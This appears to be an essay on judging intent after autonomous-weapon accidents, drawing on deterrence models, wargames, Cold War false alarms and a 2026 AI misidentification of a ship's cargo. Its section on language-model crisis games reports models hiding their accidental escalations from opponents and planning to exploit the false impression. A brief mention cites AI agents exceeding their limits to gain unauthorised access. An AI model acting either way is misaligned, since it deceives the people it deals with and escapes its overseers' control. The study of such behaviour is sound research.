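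In the illustration, a rival with very unreliable drones can sink ships deliberately and blame the software, because its neighbour never retaliates. Suppose the rival gets a chance to attack twice a century and always takes it, and that it gains a third as much from each attack as it would lose from retaliation. If it then improves its drones to *m* = 0.008, the neighbour can't simply retaliate every time, because that would deter the rival completely. Every remaining attack would then be an accident, and there would be no point in punishing any of them.

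The two sides settle in between. The rival attacks 0.8 times a century, as often as its drones malfunction, so *q* is exactly 0.5. The neighbour retaliates after one attack in three, which makes the rival's expected loss from attacking equal to its gain. Compared with when the drones were unreliable, deliberate attacks fall from 2 a century to 0.8, while wrongful retaliations rise from none to about 0.27. Better reliability still leads to some wrongful retaliation, but less than when *d* was fixed, and it now also deters attacks.

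Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, prove a more general result. In their model, several states may attack a defender, which sees only imperfect signs of whether anyone attacked and who it was. The defender retaliates against a suspect when the benefit exceeds the probability that the suspect is innocent. This is the same threshold rule, with *B* and *C* scaled to sum to 1. The model has no accidental attacks, but it does have false alarms, in which the defender sees signs of an attack that nobody made. These affect the defender's reasoning in the same way as accidental attacks would.

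Baliga and colleagues show that when false alarms become rarer, no attacker attacks more often, and the defender is at least as likely as before to retaliate after each sign of an attack. If malfunctions count as false alarms, a rival with more reliable weapons is easier to deter, but each remaining malfunction is at least as likely as before to bring retaliation.

They also show that better evidence of guilt can weaken deterrence. In one example with a single attacker, an alarm sounds after three-quarters of attacks, but also a quarter of the time when there has been no attack. The attacker attacks at one opportunity in four. The defender then learns to recognise a piece of code that only this attacker uses, and finds it after a quarter of attacks. The attacker now attacks at one opportunity in three, because when the alarm sounds but the code is missing, the defender suspects a false alarm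 and retaliates only a third of the time, instead of two-thirds.

A navy that taps its rival's command network could have the same problem. If it sometimes intercepts attack orders, it will take not intercepting one as a sign of malfunction, and the rival can exploit that. Evidence that an attack was a malfunction is safer to collect, provided nobody can fake it. A sign that often follows malfunctions but never follows ordered attacks would reduce false alarms without hiding any ordered attacks, and by the result on false alarms it would not weaken deterrence. Sinking a pair of ships does not meet that standard, because the rival can choose its targets.

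Sabotage by a third state fits the model too. A state can hide its attacks behind a more suspect one, and Baliga and colleagues find that the best states to imitate are aggressive ones whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. According to American officials, Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses when they attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. A saboteur would likewise want to tamper with a hostile state's drones that fire missiles everyone recognises, so quick and certain attribution of the weapon's origin would help the saboteur.

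A defender can deter more attacks by committing in advance to a retaliation policy, but the best policy doesn't increase retaliation after every kind of evidence. In one example, the defender does best to retaliate three-quarters of the time after a strong sign of guilt, and never after a sign that is equally likely with or without an attack. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) recommends aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and forbearance when it isn't. After an attack by an autonomous weapon, the origin may be clear but the intent unclear. The paper's model depends on the probability of guilt, so the case for forbearance still applies.

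A victim could also choose a milder response, such as sinking a few drones instead of bombing their base. This would do less damage if the attack was an accident, so it might be worth doing at a lower *q*. But in the model, having a milder option can weaken deterrence, because the victim is tempted to use that option whenever it is unsure about the attack.

### Blame and the cost of doing nothing

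Edwards and colleagues study a different uncertainty in their "blame game". The victim may not know whether the attacker is "vulnerable", meaning that blame would harm it. The victim should blame the attacker if the probability of vulnerability exceeds (*C* − *n*)/(*g* + *C*), where *g* is the gain from blaming a vulnerable attacker, *C* is the loss from blaming an invulnerable one, and *n* is the loss from doing nothing. (The formula in their conclusion differs and does not follow from the game's payoffs.) When *n* is zero, the threshold has the same form as the one for retaliation, but it applies to a different probability.

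The harm a government suffers by doing nothing, *n*, also matters when judging intent. If the public would be furious at a government that did not respond to an attack, the retaliation threshold falls to (*C* − *n*)/(*B* + *C*). If *B* and *C* are equal and *n* is 70 per cent of either, the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.15. The victim then retaliates even for attacks by the least reliable drones, where *q* is only 0.20, and punishes eight accidents a century. The sinking of a cruise ship with 1,000 passengers could easily cause that much anger.

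In the blame game, an accident can also end a peace that both sides wanted. If the victim blames the drones' owner and strikes back, the owner becomes a victim and faces the same choice. An owner that knows its drones malfunctioned will see the retaliation as an unprovoked attack and have no doubt that its neighbour intended it.

Some victims may decide that intent doesn't matter. In 2008, Israel warned Hamas, which governed Gaza, that it would hold Hamas responsible for rockets fired by another group, Islamic Jihad. Edwards and colleagues say Hamas has usually restrained Islamic Jihad. A state could likewise punish its rival for every attack by the rival's drones, which would give the rival a reason to repair the drones or withdraw them. Punishing an accident would then bring some benefit, which lowers *C* and so the threshold. This can work only if the owner is able to prevent the next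 accident. If its engineers can't find the fault, the owner may have to withdraw the whole fleet, which it may refuse to do during a crisis.

### Where the base rates could come from

Leys noted in 2018 that there were no historical data on the effects of autonomous weapons. The war in Ukraine has since produced some cases, but they provide little evidence of how often such weapons attack a country at peace with their owner.

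Waiting for data on the malfunction rate would take too long. Ten years without an accidental attack would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 0.3 a year, and all three rates in the illustration are far below that. It would take 37 such years to rule out a rate of 0.08, and about 375 to rule out 0.008. By then the owner would have replaced the drones and their software many times. Leys warns that lessons from older systems may not apply to their successors.

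Near misses are more common than attacks. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting AI security incidents, notes that people can still learn valuable lessons from events that could have caused harm but did not. A navy could record each time a rival's drones tracked or aimed at a harmless ship without firing. To estimate *m* from those records, it would need to know how many near misses occur per accidental attack, which it can only guess until some accidental attacks have happened.

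The owner knows more because it has its own test results. The CNAS paper suggests that states publish how they test military AI without revealing what their systems can do. That would help outsiders judge whether the testing is serious, but it would not give them a malfunction rate. The owner also has reasons to mislead, since it wants its weapons to look reliable before an attack and may want them to look faulty afterwards.

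An analyst could use error rates from similar systems, but the result depends on which systems count as similar. Roughly one in five US Patriot engagements in Iraq hit a friendly aircraft, but that was in wartime, and people still approved some of the shots. *Beyond Predictable Paths* mentions recent incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic in which AI agents exceeded their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Those agents ran on modern AI, as new drones might, but they were not weapons. Levi (1996), in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, stresses that the weight a base rate should carry depends on the choice of comparison group, and that sometimes there may be no single correct probability.

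Estimating *d* is mostly a political judgement about what the rival wants and what it thinks it can get away with. The estimate also has to reflect current conditions. In a crisis, deliberate attacks become more likely, but so do malfunctions, because more weapons are on patrol and their owners may let them fire on weaker evidence. If *d* rose tenfold and *m* threefold, *q* would go from 0.71 to 0.89, so a real accident would be harder to believe even though accidents would be three times as common.

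A government that cannot settle on one value of *m* can still check whether its decision depends on that value. Across the three rates in the illustration, *q* runs from 0.20 to 0.96, so the government cannot decide from the base rates alone. Evidence more than 25 times as likely after a malfunction as after an order would justify holding fire at all three rates. Evidence more than four times as likely after an order as after a malfunction would justify retaliating at all three. With weaker evidence, the government has to choose between the risk of retaliating for an accident and the risk of leaving a deliberate attack unanswered.

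## Experiments on how accidental attacks are read

The calculation of intent assumes that a victim correctly judges how likely an accident is. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, thought that governments rarely do. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), he argued that states see a rival's conduct as more centralised, planned and coordinated than it is. A government knows about its own disobedient officers and botched orders because it has to deal with them. It sees much less of the confusion in the rival's capital, so it looks for a plan that would explain what the rival did. For the neighbour whose warships have sunk, this habit would have the same effect as underestimating how often the rival's drones malfunction.

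Psychologists describe a related habit in individuals called the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's actions by their character and overlook their circumstances. In a 1967 experiment, Edward Jones and Victor Harris had students read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Even students who knew the writer had been assigned a side tended to think the writer believed it.

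A state can blame a rival's character without believing that the rival meant to attack. The neighbour might conclude that the other government is aggressive and ordered the sinking, or that it is reckless and deployed dangerous machines. The second conclusion is compatible with a malfunction and may be correct.

Jervis drew on diplomatic history, where it is often hard to establish how much planning there was. But an experimenter can decide what happened and who knows about it. No experiment so far has put people in exactly the neighbour's situation, but several have tested part of it.

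### Deaths that nobody intended

The neighbour might still want to hit back even if it knew for certain that nobody wanted its ships sunk. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang tested a similar case in *Coercion and Provocation* (2019), a study of why attacks often make a country more willing to fight. They gave an online sample of US citizens an account of a dispute between American and Chinese forces in the East China Sea, and varied what happened in it.

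Some respondents read about an attack on the US military. Others read that American and Chinese military planes flew dangerously close to each other and either nearly collided or collided, killing the American pilot. Another group read about a storm that brought down an American plane on an ordinary patrol, killing the pilot.

The attack raised the share of respondents willing to use military force to back American claims from 40 to 64 per cent. The increase could simply be because respondents now thought worse of China, since the attack also changed their beliefs about China's military intentions.

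Respondents who read about the collision judged China's intentions much like those who read about the near miss, but they preferred a higher level of escalation. If the collision had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance in only about two of every thousand such experiments. They also accepted higher economic costs, although the evidence for that was weaker. The storm crash did not make respondents more willing to stand firm on any of the four measures.

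So people became more willing to escalate without becoming more convinced that the other side was hostile. In retaliation threshold terms, *q* stayed the same and the threshold seems to have moved. Respondents' reasons fit this. Avoiding a deadly conflict mattered most to them overall, but both the attack and the collision made it matter less, and made punishing China and honouring the dead pilot matter more. Even if a government proves that its drones malfunctioned, the public in a neighbouring country may therefore still want retaliation.

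How far this applies to autonomous weapons depends on why the collision angered people. The two air forces were already in a confrontation, and respondents could blame China for flying so close even if it never wanted a crash. The storm crash involved no Chinese action. An unintended engagement falls somewhere between the two. If people object to a rival creating the danger, they would also blame the owner of a faulty drone, because it chose to deploy the drone. If the confrontation is what matters, a malfunction during a calm period might cause less anger.

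Dafoe and colleagues conclude that a minor incident in a tense region could provoke a war, but their experiment supports only the narrower claim that such an incident would increase public support for standing firm. The respondents were not responsible for the outcome, and they were told what had happened instead of having to work it out.

### Anger and certainty

A real victim has to work out what happened, probably while angry. Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024), in *Can you have it both ways?*, ask why the target of an unclaimed attack often feels sure who did it, while other countries with the same information remain doubtful. They argue that anger makes people feel certain, want someone to blame and examine evidence less carefully. They compare the target to a murder victim's family, and other countries to the jury.

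An experiment in December 2019 gave 402 people an account of a terrorist attack. In some versions somebody had claimed responsibility, and in others nobody had. Participants reported what they felt, and the experiment compared people from the target country with people from another country. It was large enough to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20-point gap in confident blame, such as 50 per cent of outsiders and 70 per cent of people from the target country confidently blaming someone.

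They say only that the results make their argument plausible, and that seems right. Subjects reported their own anger rather than being assigned it, so something else about belonging to the target country could have made them both angry and sure. They couldn't use a standard check on how much such a hidden cause might distort the result, because it doesn't work when the emotion and the judgement are both recorded as yes or no.

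The experiment is also about who carried out an attack, not whether it was intended. Terrorist attacks are deliberate, so the subjects had no reason to wonder whether this one was a mistake. Anger could plausibly make people too sure about intent as well. In a study of mock jurors that Pischedda and colleagues cite, gruesome pictures of a crime made jurors angry, more likely to convict and more confident in the prosecution's evidence. If photographs of a sinking cruise ship have the same effect, they will make the attack look more deliberate even though they contain no evidence of intent.

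This would give a victim another reason to consult its allies, who would probably be less angry.

### Lost crews, lost drones and machine speed

The strength of the response also depends on what the victim has lost. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, ran seven wargames with 28 players who had military experience. Each team of three to five acted as a US military planning cell. In the scenario, an invented country called Katunia had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft in the airspace of a US ally, and the team had 30 minutes to recommend a response. Four teams had lost an unarmed Predator drone, while the other three had lost an MC-12 and the four people on board.

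All three teams that had lost a crew recommended military strikes. None of the four teams that had lost a drone did. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one concluded, and these teams preferred measures such as diplomatic protests and shows of force.

Seven games is a small sample, but if the type of aircraft had made no difference, the chance that the three teams calling for strikes would be exactly the three that had lost a crew was only 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers using a similar story, and they too wanted a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. This was true even when the pilot survived, so deaths don't fully explain the difference.

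Katunia fired on purpose in every version, so the games don't show how people respond to accidents. They do suggest that accidents that kill sailors are the most dangerous. When two fleets of undersea drones misread each other's sonar and jamming, neither government loses any sailors, and both may settle for a protest. A neighbour that has lost two warships is in the same position as the teams that recommended strikes.

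Even the teams that had lost only a drone wanted to deter the next attack. One planned to send fighter escorts with later drones and threatened to use force if Katunia fired again. That makes sense after a deliberate shootdown, but if the cause was a malfunction, weapons running the same software may well repeat the mistake. The victim would then have to carry out its threat over a second accident or back down.

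An article on the Australian defence website The Forge doubts that uncrewed weapons make crises safer, arguing that commanders take more risks when no lives are at stake. After Iran destroyed a US Navy drone in 2019, President Trump ordered a strike but cancelled it less than an hour beforehand, and the United States carried out a cyberattack instead. Lin-Greenberg considers this response restrained, while the article considers it an escalation that Iran had not expected. Lin-Greenberg accepts that states may shoot down drones more readily if they expect a mild response, and found signs of this in another wargame. Drones could therefore lead to more incidents even if they make each one less dangerous.

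RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) reports on a wargame in which the players' forces included autonomous systems, whose speed led to inadvertent escalation. RAND describes the work as exploratory. One wargame can show that such escalation is possible, but not how often to expect it or how a victim would interpret a particular shot.

The players also raised or lowered their systems' autonomy to signal resolve. In a real crisis, this could make a malfunction harder to recognise. Suppose a government lets its drones fire more freely as a warning to a neighbour, and they then sink a ship by mistake. To recognise the mistake, the neighbour would have to believe that the government meant the threat but not the attack that followed.

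### Accidents between language models

The experiment that came closest to the neighbour's problem used language models instead of human players. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

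On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose its actual move, which could be different. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. Neither model could see the other's choice until both had committed.

Accidents became possible once a model chose a nuclear-level action, the mildest being an announcement that it was considering nuclear weapons. The program sometimes replaced the chosen action with one that was one to three steps higher, with a probability of 5, 10 or 15 per cent depending on whether the assessed risk of miscalculation was low, medium or high. The program told the affected model about the change, but the opponent saw only the harsher action.

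Accidents occurred on 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games. The state cast as the aggressor in the scenario had 34 of them, which Payne attributes to its taking more nuclear-level actions. The program prompted models to consider disclosing their accidents, but no model ever disclosed one to its opponent.

Some models saw an advantage in keeping quiet. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it was willing to escalate unpredictably, and that it could use this. Gemini planned to exploit a similar impression. Claude's reasoning once raised the opposite concern, that an accident had revealed its reluctance to escalate on purpose.

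Their opponents attributed the accidents to the other side's character. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that the other side "exhibits a consistent escalation bias". After another, Gemini wrote that Claude's side was "willing to shatter international norms to avoid the appearance of weakness". Payne calls this a textbook case of the fundamental attribution error.

Some of these judgements may have been correct. Gemini complained that its opponent had gone beyond its stated intentions in four of the last five turns. Even if each turn had a 15 per cent chance of an accident, four or more accidents would occur in only about one in 450 five-turn stretches. Most of those escalations were probably deliberate, and Claude did often go further than it had announced.

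Over the whole tournament, however, accidents were common enough that a careful opponent should have considered them. Payne's figures imply that the models acted well above their announced level about 105 times. Accidents could account for up to 44 per cent of the surprises that opponents saw if that number already includes them, and up to 30 per cent if it doesn't. A model that had suffered an accident also had good reason to suspect that its opponent could have one.

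GPT-5.2 once came close to this idea when it suggested that Claude's side might be unable to "reliably control their own escalation pathway". But Payne thinks Claude was following a deliberate strategy. If so, GPT-5.2 saw too little planning in its rival, the reverse of the mistake Jervis described.

The design of the games also encouraged the models to explain a rival's actions by its leader's character. The program told one side that the rival leader was unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures. It also reminded each model of times when its opponent had gone far beyond its announced intentions, under the heading "significant past deceptions". A large enough accident would have appeared under that heading too. A human leader whose intelligence briefing used that heading would probably also suspect deceit.

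*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique posted on an online forum, objects that accidents could only make an action harsher and that Payne counts their results as the models' own behaviour. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, two of them because an accident had raised GPT-5.2's choice to the top of the ladder. Those two games ended immediately, so no opponent could interpret the two worst accidents.

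Payne quotes models misreading accidents but does not report how often they did so. He reports that opponents de-escalated after a quarter of 268 nuclear-level actions, but does not say whether they responded differently to accidents. They could hardly have done so, since accidents and deliberate choices looked the same to them. It would be more useful to know how often a model that saw an unexpectedly harsh act mentioned a possible accident, and whether it then responded more mildly. Payne has put the full results online, so other researchers could count these cases.

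Newer models have replaced all three and may interpret accidents differently. It is also unclear how much such games reveal about people. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that wargame data are fundamentally human, because players bring professional beliefs and attitudes to risk that they might never mention in an interview.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 107 national security experts play a wargame in 21 teams, and had two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, simulate teams playing the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for 8. The simulated players rarely disagreed with one another. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change the actions they chose.

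The game examined an accident from the side of the weapon's owner. The teams advised a US president whose ships faced Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan. They first set rules for using a new AI weapon. The organisers then told every team that the weapon had not performed as intended and had killed militia members. China wanted to escalate in some games and to preserve the status quo in others. The experts' next steps depended on China's aim, so a victim's first reaction may influence whether the owner helps to calm the crisis. But the organisers had decided China's attitude in advance, and nobody had to judge from China's side whether the killings were deliberate.

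### Which steps have been tested

After a malfunction, the victim has to think of the possibility of an accident, weigh the evidence and choose a response. The weapon's owner then has to deal with that response. Experiments have studied some of these steps more than others.

| Step | Tested on | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Considering that a harsh act may be an accident | Three language models | *AI Arms and Influence* |
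| Judging from mixed evidence whether an attack was intended | No one, apparently | None found |
| Becoming surer of the culprit through anger | 402 survey subjects | Pischedda and colleagues |
| Responding to a death that neither side planned | Members of the US public | Dafoe and colleagues |
| Responding to the loss of a crew or of a drone | 28 wargame players and 158 US officers | Lin-Greenberg |
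| Handling the aftermath as the weapon's owner | 107 national security experts | Lamparth and colleagues |

The step that the neighbour's government has to take within a few hours has not been tested. It also appears that no published experiment compares retaliation after an AI error, a human error and an ordered attack that all cause the same damage.

Surveys about autonomous weapons mostly ask whether people want their own armed forces to use them. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment with a large American sample, found that attitudes depend significantly on how error-prone people believe the weapons are compared with human-operated ones. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, found less support for fully autonomous lethal force than for any other military use of AI in the survey, although average support for it fell below the scale's midpoint only in the United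 Kingdom.

These attitudes could make retaliation more or less likely. People who expect machines to make mistakes may find it easier to believe that an attack was a malfunction. But people who object to killing without human oversight may blame the owner for using such a weapon at all, and want to punish the owner even for an accident.

Nationality could matter too. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* criticises earlier experiments on support for these weapons for relying almost entirely on American respondents. Dafoe and colleagues also recruited only Americans, and Lin-Greenberg's players and officers all responded on behalf of the United States. A weaker country that cannot risk a war with the drones' owner might respond differently.

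The missing experiment need not be large. By Pischedda and colleagues' calculation, two groups of 93 people are enough to detect a 20-point difference. Four groups of that size, or 372 people, could read about the same sunken warship. One group would learn that commanders had ordered the attack, another that an officer had made a mistake, and a third that the software had malfunctioned. The fourth would get only the facts a government might have on the first day and figures for how often the rival attacks deliberately and how often its weapons malfunction. Researchers could then compare the fourth group's estimates of intent with the probability that those figures imply. Officials who might face such a decision would be harder to recruit than members of the public, but Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 officers.

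## False alarms and misidentifications

No experiment has tested the neighbour's problem, so people who write about AI and war often turn to history, especially two nuclear false alarms of the Cold War. In each, a warning system falsely indicated a missile attack, and officers had minutes to decide whether to believe it. In a more recent case, from the spring of 2026, US forces reportedly prepared to board a Chinese ship because an AI chatbot had misidentified its cargo.

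### The 1979 alarm: test data on live screens

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, showed many Soviet missiles heading for North America. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the US nuclear bomber force.

The attack looked realistic because it came from a test scenario. According to a 1981 report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, test data had got into the computer that handled live warnings. NORAD had been testing software on that computer and afterwards built a separate test centre. NORAD's engineers could not reproduce the exact failure, even though the computer was their own.

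Soviet land-based missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive, and missiles from submarines near the coast would have arrived much sooner. Senior officers held a telephone conference to assess the threat. Meanwhile about ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. NORAD's staff checked the satellites and radars that fed the computer, and none had detected a missile. After about six minutes the officers agreed there was no attack, so they did not go on to the next stage, which would have brought in President Jimmy Carter.

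Moscow learned of the alarm from the press. In a letter the US government has since declassified, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told Carter that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger". Brezhnev accepted that the alarm was an error and blamed the United States for letting it happen. This is roughly how one would want a rival to respond to a malfunction, but he was writing days later, about an alert that had harmed nobody.

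### The 1983 alarm: five missiles

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Oko, a new Soviet satellite network for detecting missile launches. The system reported one launch from the United States, then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating.

Most of what historians know about Petrov's decision comes from interviews he gave after the Soviet Union collapsed. He reasoned that a US first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, since five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate with nearly everything it had. He also distrusted Oko, which the military had rushed into service. Operators watching the satellite's visual images could not see a launch. Ground radars could not yet check the warning, because missiles would not rise above their horizon for several more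 minutes. Petrov reported a false alarm within about five minutes, although he thought the chance of a real attack was roughly even. He became sure only later, when the radars still showed nothing. Investigators eventually blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

Accounts differ on what Petrov told his superiors. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that he decided not to alert them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, says that he reported a malfunction, which matches Petrov's own account. If so, his superiors knew of his decision and could have overruled him.

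The same article says that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the warning system. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, is more doubtful, because Soviet leaders would have wanted confirmation from other sources before launching. Petrov caught the error early, so nobody found out whether his superiors would have caught it.

### The 2026 alarm: a Chinese ship

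CNN disclosed the Chinese ship incident on 18 September 2026. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military during the war with Iran, stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

The report came from an analyst at a special operations command. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst also had AI write up the result in the military's usual format, which apparently made the mistake look like ordinary, checked intelligence.

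Four people familiar with the episode told CNN that the military had prepared to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air. It is not publicly clear who approved the operation, or whether anyone had given the final order to board. Shortly before the planned start, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered the chatbot's error and called off the operation. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the ship continued its voyage.

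Keating notes that CNN's story does not explain exactly how the error was discovered. That matters for judging how lucky the United States was, because a routine review before every boarding would probably catch the next such error too, while one official's hunch might not.

US officials had neither confirmed nor disputed the story when it came out. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and that US Central Command did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP. Three Democratic senators with senior roles in overseeing intelligence and defence then asked for investigations by inspectors general. Their letter, as quoted in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), adds little confirmation because it relies on public reports and refers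 only to a "potential AI-hallucination".

The account rests on anonymous sources. One of them called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. Feng (2026) reports in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* that CNN also could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

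In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. US forces shadowed the ship for weeks, until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found no such chemicals on board. Washington refused to apologise, and China protested but did not use force. The affair shows that bad intelligence about a Chinese cargo can cause a serious dispute without causing a war, and that such errors can happen without AI. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous than an inspection in port, particularly if somebody had started shooting, but "almost started a war" may still be too strong.

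### An order based on a machine's error

If the boarding had gone ahead, China would have faced something between a malfunction and a hostile plan. People would have ordered it through the proper chain of command, and the boarding teams would have followed orders, but those who gave the orders would have believed something false because of a machine.

The usual evidence of intent would have misled China here. A Chinese intelligence service that intercepted US communications would have found real orders issued before the event. China could also have asked the shipping company what was on board. If the cargo was innocent, Beijing would have known that the accusation was false, and might have concluded that Washington had invented it as a pretext. The evidence for an honest mistake was in the analyst's exchanges with the chatbot. Only the United States could produce these, and doing so might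 have meant revealing classified intercepts.

Retaliation would also have made more sense than it does after a pure malfunction, because commanders who expect retaliation for a wrongful boarding have a reason to check the next report more carefully. China could therefore have gained something by punishing even an honest mistake.

In one respect, this kind of error is easier to recover from than the sinking of two warships. A boarding party would have searched the ship and found out what it was carrying. If nobody had been hurt, the United States could have released the ship the same day.

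### Which safeguards remain after a real strike

People caught the three errors in different ways. Petrov noticed that the pattern of attack was implausible, NORAD's officers checked other sensors, and in 2026 someone checked the evidence behind a polished report. In all three cases, people also had a little time before they had to act.

An implausible attack pattern is less helpful for identifying an error after a real strike. Petrov could dismiss five missiles because no sane government would begin a nuclear war with so few. Below the nuclear level, small, isolated attacks are common, and states use them to send messages. If a rival's drones sink two warships and then do nothing, that could be a malfunction or a warning. The 1979 alarm also shows that this safeguard is unreliable, since the test data depicted the sort of attack NORAD expected. A drone trained on realistic raids might likewise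 make mistakes that look like a deliberate attack.

The loss of the second sensor matters more. Suppose a radar would miss only one real missile attack in a hundred. If a satellite reports an attack, a blank radar screen is about a hundred times more likely under a false alarm than under a real attack. Evidence that strong would have justified holding fire at every malfunction rate in the earlier illustration. After the warships have sunk, however, every sensor correctly confirms the attack, so the victim needs evidence about what the rival's leaders decided. It could check whether the rival had put its other forces on alert or moved its fleet out of port, as a government expecting retaliation probably would. But a rival that wanted surprise might skip those precautions, so their absence is much weaker evidence than a blank radar screen.

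Waiting exposes a false alarm but does not by itself show why a real strike happened, and anger at home may grow in the meantime. But the victim of a limited strike usually has more time to decide than NORAD or Petrov, who had only minutes because a real attack might have destroyed their countries' weapons before they could be used. A government that has lost two ships can still retaliate a week later, unless it has reason to think the rest of its fleet is about to be hit.

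The victim's government may have sceptics too, but they will be in a weaker position than Petrov, who knew Oko's weaknesses from working with it. An adviser who suspects a software fault would be talking about a foreign weapon that probably nobody in the room has operated, to colleagues who have just lost several hundred sailors.

AI may also make sceptics rarer. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school which found that people using language models spend less and less time checking the results, and rely on the AI's judgement even when they know it is wrong. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to question where their data came from, but that AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of the sources. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises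 the concern that a future Petrov might defer to the machine, or that a state which trusted its warning software completely might not keep anyone in Petrov's job. It also gives reasons to expect more caution. Armed forces test critical systems strictly, and the United States declared in 2022 that it would keep a human involved in all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That pledge does not cover cases like the Chinese ship, which was a matter for conventional forces.

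### Why false alarms say little about misread malfunctions

Pessimists and optimists both draw lessons from the false alarms of 1979 and 1983, and both assume that a false alarm poses the same problem as an accidental strike mistaken for a deliberate one. Pessimists say that machine errors nearly caused nuclear war, so a malfunctioning AI weapon could easily cause one. Optimists reply that people caught those errors and would probably recognise a malfunction too.

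In 1979 and 1983 the officers were judging their own country's equipment and had some experience of its errors. A 1980 report by US senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted 147 occasions in 18 months when NORAD's officers had to confer about a possible threat. After dozens of those, an officer has good reason to doubt the next warning. The neighbour in the undersea case has no such experience, because the drones belong to somebody else and may never have attacked anyone before.

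No weapon had been fired in either Cold War case, so nobody was dead and no public was demanding a response. The officers had to decide whether an attack was under way, not why a rival had attacked. Their success therefore gives the optimists little support. The two cases don't help the pessimists much either, because the alarms were so dangerous due to the pressure to launch within minutes, which the victim of a limited strike would often not face.

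The incident with the Chinese ship is a closer parallel because the error nearly led to an act against another country. It is evidence that AI errors can pass through much of a military organisation. But the Americans stopped before the Chinese government had anything to interpret, so we can only guess how Beijing would have read the boarding.

False alarms are better evidence of how unintended engagements begin. An autonomous weapon fires when it classifies something as a threat. If NORAD's computers had controlled a weapon that fired at every sign serious enough for officers to confer about, it would have fired nearly twice a week. No designer would set the threshold that low, but at any threshold the weapon fires without an officer reviewing the alarm, and the first person to doubt the alarm may be in the country that has just been hit.

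## Real strikes whose intent was disputed

In each case below, unlike that of the Chinese ship, something exploded, sank or crossed a border, and a government had to decide what the other side had intended. Investigators have since traced most of these incidents to error, but only some victims have accepted that explanation.

### Attacks that the victim took for deliberate

The battleship USS Maine blew up in Havana harbour on the evening of 15 February 1898, and about 260 of its crew died. Cuba was a Spanish colony in revolt, and many Americans wanted Spain to leave. The captain cabled Washington that the public should suspend judgement until he could report further. But Theodore Roosevelt, then assistant secretary of the navy, wrote privately the next day that he believed the Spaniards had sunk the ship by "dirty treachery", and predicted that the sinking would officially be recorded as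 an accident.

After a four-week inquiry, a US Navy court concluded that a mine had exploded under the USS Maine, though it could not say who had laid it. Divers had found part of the keel bent upwards. Spanish investigators, whom the Americans kept from examining the wreck closely, blamed an explosion inside the ship. Witnesses had seen no column of water and no dead fish, and a mine would normally produce both. Spain proposed a joint investigation, but the United States refused, and by late April 1898 the two countries were at war.

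Later investigators disagreed. A second navy board, in 1911, also blamed a mine but put it in a different place. In a 1976 study, Admiral Hyman Rickover blamed a fire in a coal bunker next to the ship's ammunition. Computer modelling for National Geographic in 1998 left both explanations open. It is still not certain that the ship was attacked.

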